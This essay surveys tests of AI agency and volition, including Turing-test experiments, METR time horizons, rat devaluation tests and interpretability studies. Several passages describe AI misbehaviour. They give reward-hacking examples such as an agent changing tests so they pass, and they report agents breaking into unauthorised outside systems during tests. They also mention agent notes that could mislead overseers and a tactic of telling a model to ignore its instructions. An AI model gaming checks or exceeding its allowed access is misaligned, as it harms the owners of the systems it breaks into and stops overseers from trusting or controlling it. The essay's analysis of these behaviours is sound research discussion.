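*NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter, argues that engineers will probably need to learn from animals. Its main evidence is the history of machine vision. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and that others combine information over a wider area. Computer scientists took up the idea and wrote separate programs to find edges, infer shape from shading and track motion, hoping to combine them into a machine that could see. For decades the results were poor. The programs failed when the lighting changed or one object partly hid another.

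The essay predicts a similar disappointment for people who combine modules for perception, planning and action and expect to get an agent. Animals balance many competing aims over long periods, and neuroscientists do not yet know how. The essay contrasts mice, which raid a pantry day after day, with language-model agents, which it says nobody would trust to submit a grant proposal through a government website. The grant example may already be out of date, but robots still have trouble with much that a mouse does easily.

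The history supports the warning that agency may be harder than it looks, but not the claim that neuroscience will provide the solution. The approach that failed was based on neuroscience, and the essay acknowledges that researchers later built successful vision systems and that it is debatable how much understanding this brought. Sutton draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In his account, researchers discarded the hand-made edge detectors, and neural networks that learned from examples did much better with only a few built-in assumptions.

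One of those assumptions partly supports the essay. Modern vision networks often use convolution, which applies the same small detector to every part of an image, and the engineers who developed it drew on Hubel and Wiesel's work on the brain. That work helped them, although nobody had to understand vision before building a machine that could recognise a face. If agency follows the same course, a few facts about animals may help engineers a great deal, and a full theory of volition may come later or not at all.

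The essay also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." This means that anyone who understands something can create it. The knowledge claim is the converse, that anyone who can create something must understand it, so it could be false even if Feynman's remark is true.

The Transmitter has also published the opposing view. As summarised on its *NeuroAI* page, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that much of AI's recent success came from methods that moved away from neuroscience, and predicts that the trend will continue.

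Supporters of the same expectation have also made a more philosophical argument in online discussions about AI. Biologists studying an unfamiliar organism, or hackers studying an undocumented program, usually poke at it, record what happens and improve their guesses. They have to work this way partly because, as the mathematician Henry Rice proved, no general procedure can work out what every possible program will do from its code. AI researchers make progress in much the same way, so they will probably build agents before anyone has a general theory of mind or action. Some philosophers add that such a theory would explain what agency consists in, not what enables it.

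Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but people understand particular programs every day, so the theorem matters less here than it may seem. The rest of the argument is persuasive, but it is a forecast, and experimenting with a system works best when mistakes do little harm.

### Whether building agents safely requires a theory

Mistakes with a capable agent may do harm. Some writers therefore claim, more modestly, that people can build agents without a theory of agency but cannot build them safely without one. The NeuroAI essay says that what researchers hope to learn from animals will also help keep AI systems in line with human values. Another essay listed by The Transmitter urges researchers to find out what makes the brain both flexible and dependable before an agent with the wrong goals does serious damage.

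Engineers can build a reinforcement learning agent without a theory of agency, but they have reason to worry that they won't be able to predict what it will do. The designer must specify a reward, and the program will learn whatever behavior earns it. A cleaning robot rewarded for each gram of dust it collects might learn to tip the dust out and collect it again. A software agent rewarded when its tests pass might learn to change the tests.

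*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that people already have most of the theory they need. It says language agents form and revise plans according to their beliefs and desires, so ordinary psychology can predict their behaviour much as it predicts a colleague's. This should make it easier to give an agent the right goal, check that it keeps that goal in new situations, and see why it did something. The argument holds only if the agent's written beliefs and plans guide what it does. The agent that merely copied its lock from other code would mislead anyone who relied on its notes.

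Richens and colleagues suggest that testers could extract an agent's world model and use it to check whether its plans are safe. The extracted model should be most accurate for the most capable agents, the ones people have most reason to worry about. But because the tester chooses the goals, the method can reveal what an agent's choices imply about the world, but not whether the agent has some other goal that nobody gave it.

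Even if safety requires a theory, that theory may not have to be about human volition. Early steam boilers often exploded, and engineers made them safer by studying steam and metal, not the horses that the engines replaced. Knowledge of people would help to the extent that language models have learned human patterns, such as cheating under pressure. But reproducing human volition exactly would not guarantee safety, because people with normal wills lie, steal and start wars. The builders of a software agent most need to know which of its internal states lead to which actions, and whether those links will stay the same when the agent has more power than it had in testing.

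## What the views predict about conversation and task tests, and the results

Researchers can test an agent by examining its internal states or by giving it something to do. The second kind of test is easier to run, and the views about volition predict different results for it.

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | Machines without human-like mechanisms will fail at tests such as conversation with a determined judge or long practical tasks | A machine that lacks the mechanisms passes |
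| Constitutive claim | Machines may pass, but those without human-like mechanisms will still not be agents | No test result, only an argument that agency does not require the mechanisms |
| Functional view | Machines can pass without human mechanisms if their states play the right roles | Machines whose states play those roles keep failing until engineers add something specifically human |
| Engineering view | Machines trained for performance will pass, although nobody designed volition into them | Progress stops, and resumes only when engineers copy a human mechanism |

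It is not always clear whether a machine lacks the mechanisms in question. Language models have no hormones, hunger or living body, but training may have given them states that work like intentions or emotions. If a language model passes a test, its success is strong evidence against the claim that passing requires a body, but weaker evidence against the claim that passing requires something that plays the role of emotion.

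Failures are harder to interpret, because a supporter of the engineering view can always say that next year's model will succeed. The functional view doesn't imply that anyone will build a successful machine soon, nor does it treat every pass as proof of agency, since Block's look-up machine would pass. A deadline makes failure more informative, and one argument about the capability claim has had a deadline since 2002.

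### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

In that year, Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which.

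Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that computers cannot have human experiences because they have nothing resembling a human body, sense organs, feelings or awareness. He thought a smart judge could expose a computer by asking about those experiences. He also thought emotion was at least as basic as cognition, because feelings limit what a person can think.

Kapor also asked how a computer would acquire the knowledge it needed. Kurzweil expected it to learn partly from scanned books. Kapor replied that most human knowledge, especially of physical and emotional experience, is tacit: people never put it into words. He argued that a machine that had read a whole library would still lack what people learn by living in a body. A test can refute this version of the capability claim, because Kapor was predicting what judges would be able to detect.

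Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, answered that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual. He agreed that emotion was basic, and expected efforts to reverse-engineer the brain to focus mainly on understanding it. In discussing consciousness, he distinguished the ability to reflect on oneself, which affects performance, from conscious experience, which the test does not measure. He thought a machine would need more than human intelligence to pass, because it would have to defend an invented life story.

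Kurzweil therefore accepted a form of the knowledge claim. He thought engineers would first learn how the brain works and then build machines that used its methods. He and Kapor disagreed mainly about whether that was possible in time. But Kurzweil did not argue that using the brain's methods was the only way to build such machines, so he did not have to accept the full claim that understanding must come first.

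Both men were wrong about what it would take for a machine to do well in a Turing test. The machines that now do best learned mainly from written text, which Kapor thought could not contain the necessary knowledge, and their developers built them without first understanding how human emotion works.

### Jones and Bergen's Turing tests

The best evidence comes from experiments that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first made public in 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, one participant was the interrogator and exchanged messages with another participant and a machine on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator decided which was human.

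The machines included three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Some of the language models received only a short prompt with some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

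| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators could not tell the machine from the person, they would pick the machine as the human half the time. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its rate was not significantly below 50%. This criterion is lenient with small samples. Undergraduates picked LLaMa with the persona in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so they may have had some ability to spot it. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much stronger, because both groups picked it significantly more often than the real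 person. The low rate for ELIZA shows that interrogators were not just guessing.

Jones and Bergen defend giving the model a persona, which may seem like cheating, on the grounds that every program needs instructions and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. GPT-4.5 could play a character convincingly once somebody else had chosen it, but they acknowledge that the models could not easily work out for themselves which behaviour would seem human.

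Interrogators asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written so much about things like being in love or feeling the wind on their face. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, although few tried this. Much of the knowledge that Kapor considered tacit was apparently available in text, at least in enough detail for a short conversation.

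Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with 205 Prolific participants and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. When GPT-5 and LLaMa had the persona, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%. They picked ELIZA in 17%.

Jones and Bergen interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct measure of intelligence. It measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human. Some participants judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic and they expected an AI to be polite. The test measures volition even less well than intelligence, because the interrogator always writes first and the witness only has to reply. A machine could pass without ever starting something or persisting when it became difficult.

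### Better judges and the rules of the bet

Whether a machine passes also depends on who is judging. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and had computer programs pick out the human in each pair. The original interrogators had been right about 55% of these pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, was right about 89%.

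The persona reduced the accuracy of people and language models more than that of GPTZero. When the machine used it, interrogators were right only 40% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 59% of the time, while GPTZero did about as well as before. GPTZero relies largely on statistical patterns in the text, so the machines' writing still differed from people's in ways that ordinary readers missed. This does not support Kapor's argument, because he expected a judge to notice that the machine had no human experience, and GPTZero detected something closer to a difference in style. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, whose writing has different patterns, although the two best language models identified ELIZA every time.

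Machines have done worse in spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took no speech system for a human more than 38% of the time, compared with 87% for people speaking English and 70% for people speaking Chinese. The systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer among the strongest models. These percentages can't be compared with Jones and Bergen's, because the judges did not have to choose between a person and a machine.

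The bet has stricter rules than any of these experiments. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, explains that three judges must each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. That is eight times as long as the longer of Jones and Bergen's conversations. At least two judges must then decide that the computer is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. It could meet the ranking requirement with these results:

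| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Person A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Person B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Person C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The computer doesn't have to seem more human than everyone else, since it ties with B and C here. But the judges could be much harder to fool than Jones and Bergen's participants. The committee that chooses the judges includes Kapor or someone he appoints, so it could pick experts who know the mistakes language models make.

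Jones and Bergen's results therefore leave the bet open, and Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to win it. He was unimpressed when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, and he expected a long period of dubious claims before a genuine pass.

### METR's time horizons

Long tasks are a better test than conversation of the capacities people associate with volition, because an agent must keep pursuing a goal, notice when a plan has failed and decide when to stop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarises performance on such tasks as a time horizon. It finds out how long skilled people take on each of a set of tasks, most of them involving software, and then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the agent succeeds in half of its attempts.

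To estimate it, METR fits a curve that can be written as

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. An employer who needs an 80% success rate would care more about the 15-minute figure than the one-hour figure. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, since the agent may do an hour of human work in a few minutes.

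*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Later models have much longer horizons, but those estimates have wide margins of error.

| Model | METR's first estimate | 95% confidence interval | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 1 to 4.5 hours | 3 hours 34 minutes |
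| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours | About 12 hours |

The later estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which used a revised set of tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The intervals are wide because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge these models. METR also evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

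Even the lower ends of these intervals count against the capability claim. A task that takes an engineer several hours, such as the payment repair, often requires an agent to abandon one approach and try another. Language-model agents now complete many such tasks, even though they have no bodily needs and nobody built a copy of human volition into them.

METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work, and that a horizon of several hours does not mean an agent can do any job a person does in that time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Benchmarks favour work that people can specify precisely and computers can score, so they can make agents look better or worse than they are in practice.

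### Open-ended research and housework

Research is hard to specify precisely because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on using the model and more computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

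They rejected both. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6, and the other scored 1. The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents failed mainly at judgement. They began with ambitious hypotheses much like those of the original authors, but rejected them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

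The agents could have done better with the resources they had. Other AI systems regularly reviewed their work and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But when these reviewers challenged the basis of the research, the agents usually narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half their budget unspent, and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

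These are failures in sustaining, revising and stopping an activity, which all belong to volition. In Bratman's terms, the agents reconsidered their ambitious plans too readily and their weaker plans too reluctantly. A defender of the capability claim could also compare the agents to E.V.R., the patient whose case helped motivate the somatic marker hypothesis. He could solve problems described to him but made bad decisions in his own life.

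The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the agents failed because they had no emotions. The collaborators disagreed about whether the problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get locked into a belief. Perhaps the agents had too little training on projects where success takes days to judge. If engineers could fix the problem with better training, or with a rule that forced an agent to reconsider after several bad reviews, the agents wouldn't need a human-like mechanism.

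The study also covered only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Developers have since released stronger models, which might do better.

Agents also struggle with some more ordinary office work. Snorkel AI, a company that develops benchmarks, reports that the best models complete only 34.7% of a set of senior-level software tasks to the standard it requires, and that the best score is 15.8% on another set, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. The company deliberately looks for tasks that current agents find difficult, so these scores show that agents have weaknesses but don't measure how common those weaknesses are.

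Household robots are further behind. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams competed to get a simulated robot to do 50 household tasks. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes the winning entry, which scored 26% on a scale that gives credit for partly completed tasks. That score is far below what language models achieve on many office tasks, though robots may have improved since.

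Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge is more convincing for physical tasks than for conversation. People have written a great deal about love but very little about how hard to grip a wet plate. A robot needs a body and plenty of practice to learn such things, though the body doesn't have to be alive. Engineers also have much less recorded movement than text to train it on.

Some agents have also done more than anyone asked. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests, though no one had authorised those targets. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the agents in OpenAI's case seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them. If so, they had formed their own aim, but probably as a means of completing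 their assigned task.

### How far the capability claim survives

If the capability claim means that a machine needs a living body or bodily feelings, it has failed for short conversations and for many software tasks that take a skilled person hours. Nobody has shown that it is false for two-hour interviews with expert judges, open-ended research or housework.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Conversation and long tasks may require states that play the same roles as emotion and intention, and language models may pass the tests because they acquired such states in training. Performance tests cannot rule this out. To test it, researchers would have to find those states and interfere with them, or change the value of an outcome and see whether the agent still pursues it. But this version gives little support to the prerequisite thesis, because it relies on the convergence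 claim.

Defenders of the stronger version can point to tasks that machines still fail, but they would have to show that machines fail them because they lack a human mechanism. They would also have to say in advance which tasks machines will keep failing, and for how long. Kapor, to his credit, named a test and a date. Without such predictions, defenders can always revise the claim to cover whatever machines cannot do yet.

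### Why no pass refutes the constitutive claim

In *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord (1992) predicted that AI would produce robots that pass stronger and stronger versions of the Turing test, but that the attempt to build a person would fail. He argued that persons have features no automaton can have, such as free will. If he is right, a robot could eventually converse, work and keep house as well as any human without being a person.

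The results so far fit the first half of this forecast but do not support the second, because functionalists also expect machines to pass. Bringsjord was writing about persons, and not all agents are persons, but a defender of the constitutive claim can make the same kind of argument about agency.

On the constitutive claim, agency is more like a banknote, which is genuine only if the right bank issued it. A forged note is still a forgery even if every shopkeeper accepts it. On the functional view, agency is more like addition, and nobody objects that a calculator only imitates addition because it works differently from a brain. Performance tests cannot decide between the two views, because a good forgery and a good calculator both pass.

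Turing suggested that if people could not distinguish a machine from a human, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that investigators can find other grounds by looking inside the machine or learning how it was made. The defender must then say which internal difference matters and why. The defender cannot answer that the human mechanism lets people do something the machine can't, because that is the capability claim again, which a machine might refute.

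## Tests that look for the causes of a system's behaviour

A functionalist also needs to look inside a machine, because Block's look-up machine would pass every performance test. Tests of inner causes follow the logic of List's two counterfactuals. The tester changes one thing that may be producing an action, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the action changes. Animal psychologists have used this logic since the early 1980s to find out whether an animal acts because of what it expects to get.

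### Outcome devaluation in rats

Suppose a rat presses a lever for food pellets. It may press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or pressing may have become a habit that the sight of the lever triggers, whatever the pellet is now worth. Both kinds of rat press steadily. Psychologists distinguish them by a procedure called outcome devaluation:

1. The rat learns to press the lever for food.
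2. Away from the lever, experimenters make the food unattractive. They either let the rat eat its fill of it or follow the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenters count its presses.

If the rat presses less than rats whose food kept its value, it must be combining the knowledge that pressing leads to this food with the knowledge that the food is no longer worth having. Psychologists call such pressing goal-directed. If the rat presses as much as the others, it is acting from habit. Experimenters withhold the food in the last step because even a habitual rat would stop once it had pressed, tasted the pellet and disliked it. They also need the comparison with other rats because any rat slows down when pressing brings nothing.

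Animals sometimes pass devaluation tests and sometimes fail them. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour of drink they had been earning than after filling up on another flavour. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats with two levers that earned different foods pressed less on the lever whose food they had just eaten. But in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats whose saccharin had made them ill cut their intake from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres, yet pressed the saccharin lever as much as before. In *Stimulus control of habits*, devaluing the pellets also had no effect on rats' pressing while no pellets came, and reduced it only when pellets arrived again.

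The same animal can pass a test of goal-directedness with one action and fail it with another. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had received amphetamine kept pressing a lever for food they no longer liked, but went less often to the tray where it used to arrive. Goal-directedness therefore belongs to particular actions, so researchers should ask which of a software agent's actions depend on its goals, not only whether it has any.

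### Model-free and model-based control

Reinforcement learning offers an explanation of the two kinds of pressing. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how good each action is, as the robot did when it learned the way to its charger, and changes the estimate only after trying the action. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value when it has to choose. Suppose a pellet was worth 10 to a rat but is worth −5 now that it has made the rat ill.

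| Learner | What it has stored | Value of pressing before the illness | Value on returning to the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Pressing is worth 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Model-based | Pressing brings a pellet, and a pellet is now worth −5 | 10 | −5 |

The model-free rat keeps pressing because nothing has happened at the lever to correct its estimate. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a theory in which the brain uses both methods and favours whichever is more reliable. Early in training, the model-free estimates are poor, so the model-based system controls behaviour. After long training, those estimates are stable but simulating the future is still error-prone, so habit takes over.

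A third kind of learner would also pass the devaluation test, but without planning. It stores which outcomes an action will eventually lead to, but not the steps in between, and multiplies them by their current value. Researchers call this stored forecast a successor representation. Experimenters can distinguish this learner from a model-based one by changing where a route leads without changing the value of the food. Suppose a door leads to a corridor and the corridor leads to food. Experimenters put the rat directly in the corridor, where it finds that the food is gone. A model-based rat will then avoid the door, but a rat with a successor representation will choose it again because its stored forecast still links the door to food.

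In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) uses the difference between kinds of learning to tell which artificial systems are agents. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts if it has learned to behave in a certain way because an inner state indicates something about its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this standard, but so does AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, and hardly anyone thinks AlexNet pursues a goal. Its trainers showed it the right label for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must produce some outputs because they help it do well later. A program that learns an Atari game from the score meets this condition, because it may have to make moves that score nothing at first to reach a position where it can score.

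That program is model-free, so on Butlin's account a system that acts from habit can be an agent in a minimal sense. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, reserves a more demanding kind of agency, which may reasonably be called acting for reasons, for systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead. By contrast, Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, compare model-free behaviour to fast, unreflective human thinking and challenge the assumption that purposeful behaviour requires planning. Few would deny that people who drive home out of habit are acting. But a driver who keeps taking the old route after moving house is not responding to a reason at that moment, and this is the difference Butlin wants to capture.

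Butlin's condition also implies that a language model might become an agent only in the later part of its training. Pretraining resembles AlexNet's training more than the Atari player's, because the model is given the correct next word and its predictions don't affect what comes next. In reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, however, an early action such as reading a log can lead to reward much later.

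### A devaluation test for a language-model agent

An experimenter could adapt the rats' test for an agent that works through a queue of small office jobs. Checking an invoice earns a red voucher and sorting a message earns a blue one. The agent's instructions are to obtain as much computing time as it can, and either voucher buys a minute. After 100 jobs, a notice on an unrelated page announces that red vouchers have expired, without mentioning invoices. The program then stops reporting which vouchers the agent has earned, just as the lever stops delivering food in the rats' test.

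The experimenter then counts the next 20 jobs. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* gives an index for the rats' version, which here becomes

index = (blue jobs − red jobs) / (blue jobs + red jobs)

If the agent sorts 16 messages and checks 4 invoices, the index is 12/20, or 0.6. If it does 10 of each, the index is 0. Half the runs should devalue the blue vouchers instead, in case the agent prefers messages. Some runs should carry a notice that changes only the design of the red vouchers, in case any mention of them discourages the agent. In another version, the notice says that invoices now earn blue vouchers, which tests whether the agent can adjust when a task earns a different voucher.

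A current agent would probably pass the basic version, because the notice and the earlier jobs are in the text it reads, and people have written a great deal about worthless coupons. A harder version would train the preference into the model itself, using reinforcement learning to reward checking invoices over many thousands of jobs. Only then would developers announce that the vouchers are worthless. This is closer to the long training given to a rat, and an agent that kept checking invoices would be showing something like a habit.

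No published study appears to have run the full test on a language-model agent. The closest result comes from research on how hard language models try.

### Measuring goal-directedness from the outside

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal. An incapable agent can have plenty of it and a capable one very little. Their measure is

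GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full capability − random result)

All three are averages. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The researchers tested eight models on tasks with up to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave a slightly different answer each time. The researchers also tested each model's measuring accuracy separately, then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy. If the blocks are 5, 6, 8 and 9 centimetres high, random pairs average 14 centimetres. A model that could average 16.5 with its measuring accuracy but actually averages 15.5 has gained 1.5 of a possible 2.5 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.6.

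The other three tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite failed moves and interruptions by Wikipedia passages, and to do all of this while also measuring the blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially where they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the length of the text did not explain the difference. The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

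Gemini 2.0 Flash also built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter, so why bother. This is a little like devaluation, because the model did less when told that the result had no value. But the message devalued the entire task, so the experiment could not show whether the model connects a particular action with a particular outcome. The model may simply have learned that people who receive such messages write careless answers.

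Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stops taking measurements early may be pursuing another goal acquired in training, such as finishing quickly. The researchers tested the models in March and April 2025, and later models may do more to pursue the goal they are given.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. First they construct imaginary agents that pursue the goal with every degree of competence, and then they keep the one that predicts the real system best. For a single choice among n options, the score is

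MEG = average of [ln q − ln(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and q is the probability that the best imaginary agent gives to what the system actually does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best imaginary agent does the same, so the average of ln q is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

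| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, and is no more likely to behave that way by accident.

They tested the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. The more random moves an agent made, the lower its score. The score for the designer's goal also fell when the target area was enlarged, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it. But when the method searched for the goal that best fitted the agents' behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agents always headed for the nearest part of the target.

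A rat that reliably presses for food it likes would get the same score whether it pressed from habit or for the sake of the food. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure covers behaviour only in the situations observed, and suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from spurious ones. The score also depends on what the tester records. Any system that never varies its response counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so they think measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. This measure and that of Everitt and colleagues bear little on the convergence claim, since neither examines the structure that produces the behaviour.

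### Finding and altering plans inside a network

Researchers who look inside a network often begin with a probe, a small program that learns to read some fact from the network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to look for information about an agent's goal before and after the model reasons in writing. It also tests the agent's behaviour by placing it in a grid and changing the layout without changing the difficulty, which should make no difference to an agent that is really pursuing the goal.

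A successful probe shows that a system contains the information, but not that it uses it. The world-model theorem has the same limitation. To show that a plan guides behaviour, researchers have to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes too, as Anthropic's researchers did with patterns for emotions.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic did this with rhyming verse. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". Before it wrote any of that line, its internal activity already contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had therefore chosen the final word in advance and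 selected the earlier words to reach it, which is part of the role Bratman gave to intentions.

This result supports the convergence claim to some extent, because the developers trained the model to predict text and nobody wrote a planning procedure for it. But the model learned from poems by people who plan their rhymes, so it may have picked up a human method. The plan also covered only one line, so the experiment does not show that the model can keep to an intention for hours.

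A game-playing program gives better evidence because it was not trained on human text. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable by pushing one into a corner. The researchers used probes to find the network's internal representations of where it would move and push the boxes. When they altered these representations, the network tended to follow the altered plan. Its developers had trained it with a model-free method and had not given it a planning procedure, so the term "model-free" describes how a system learns and does not rule out planning.

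This result clearly supports the convergence claim for planning, but it may not support the claim for goals. The network had only ever been given one goal, and it might keep planning how to push boxes onto targets after the targets had become worthless. A system could therefore plan like a model-based learner and still fail a devaluation test. The network's design also helped it plan, because it could repeat its internal computation several times before each move.

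*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), which bears on habits, describes an agent with two parts, one of which learns a simpler version of what the other does. After training under certain settings, one part behaved like a model-based learner and the other like a model-free one, much as psychologists describe in people and rats. The designers had not assigned these roles, which again supports the convergence claim. But training divided the roles only within a structure the designers had chosen, with two parts and a pressure towards simplicity.

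In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models. The idea of a workspace comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a limited shared space that makes it available to all of them. A structure like this would support the convergence claim, because nobody sets out to build a workspace into a language model. It would also help to answer Block, because his look-up machine lacks a single state that many processes can read. However, some sharing is unsurprising in these models, because each layer adds its results to a common stream that later layers read. And Baars's theory is about which information becomes conscious, so a workspace would not show that a model chooses or perseveres as people do.

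### Why the results are hard to interpret

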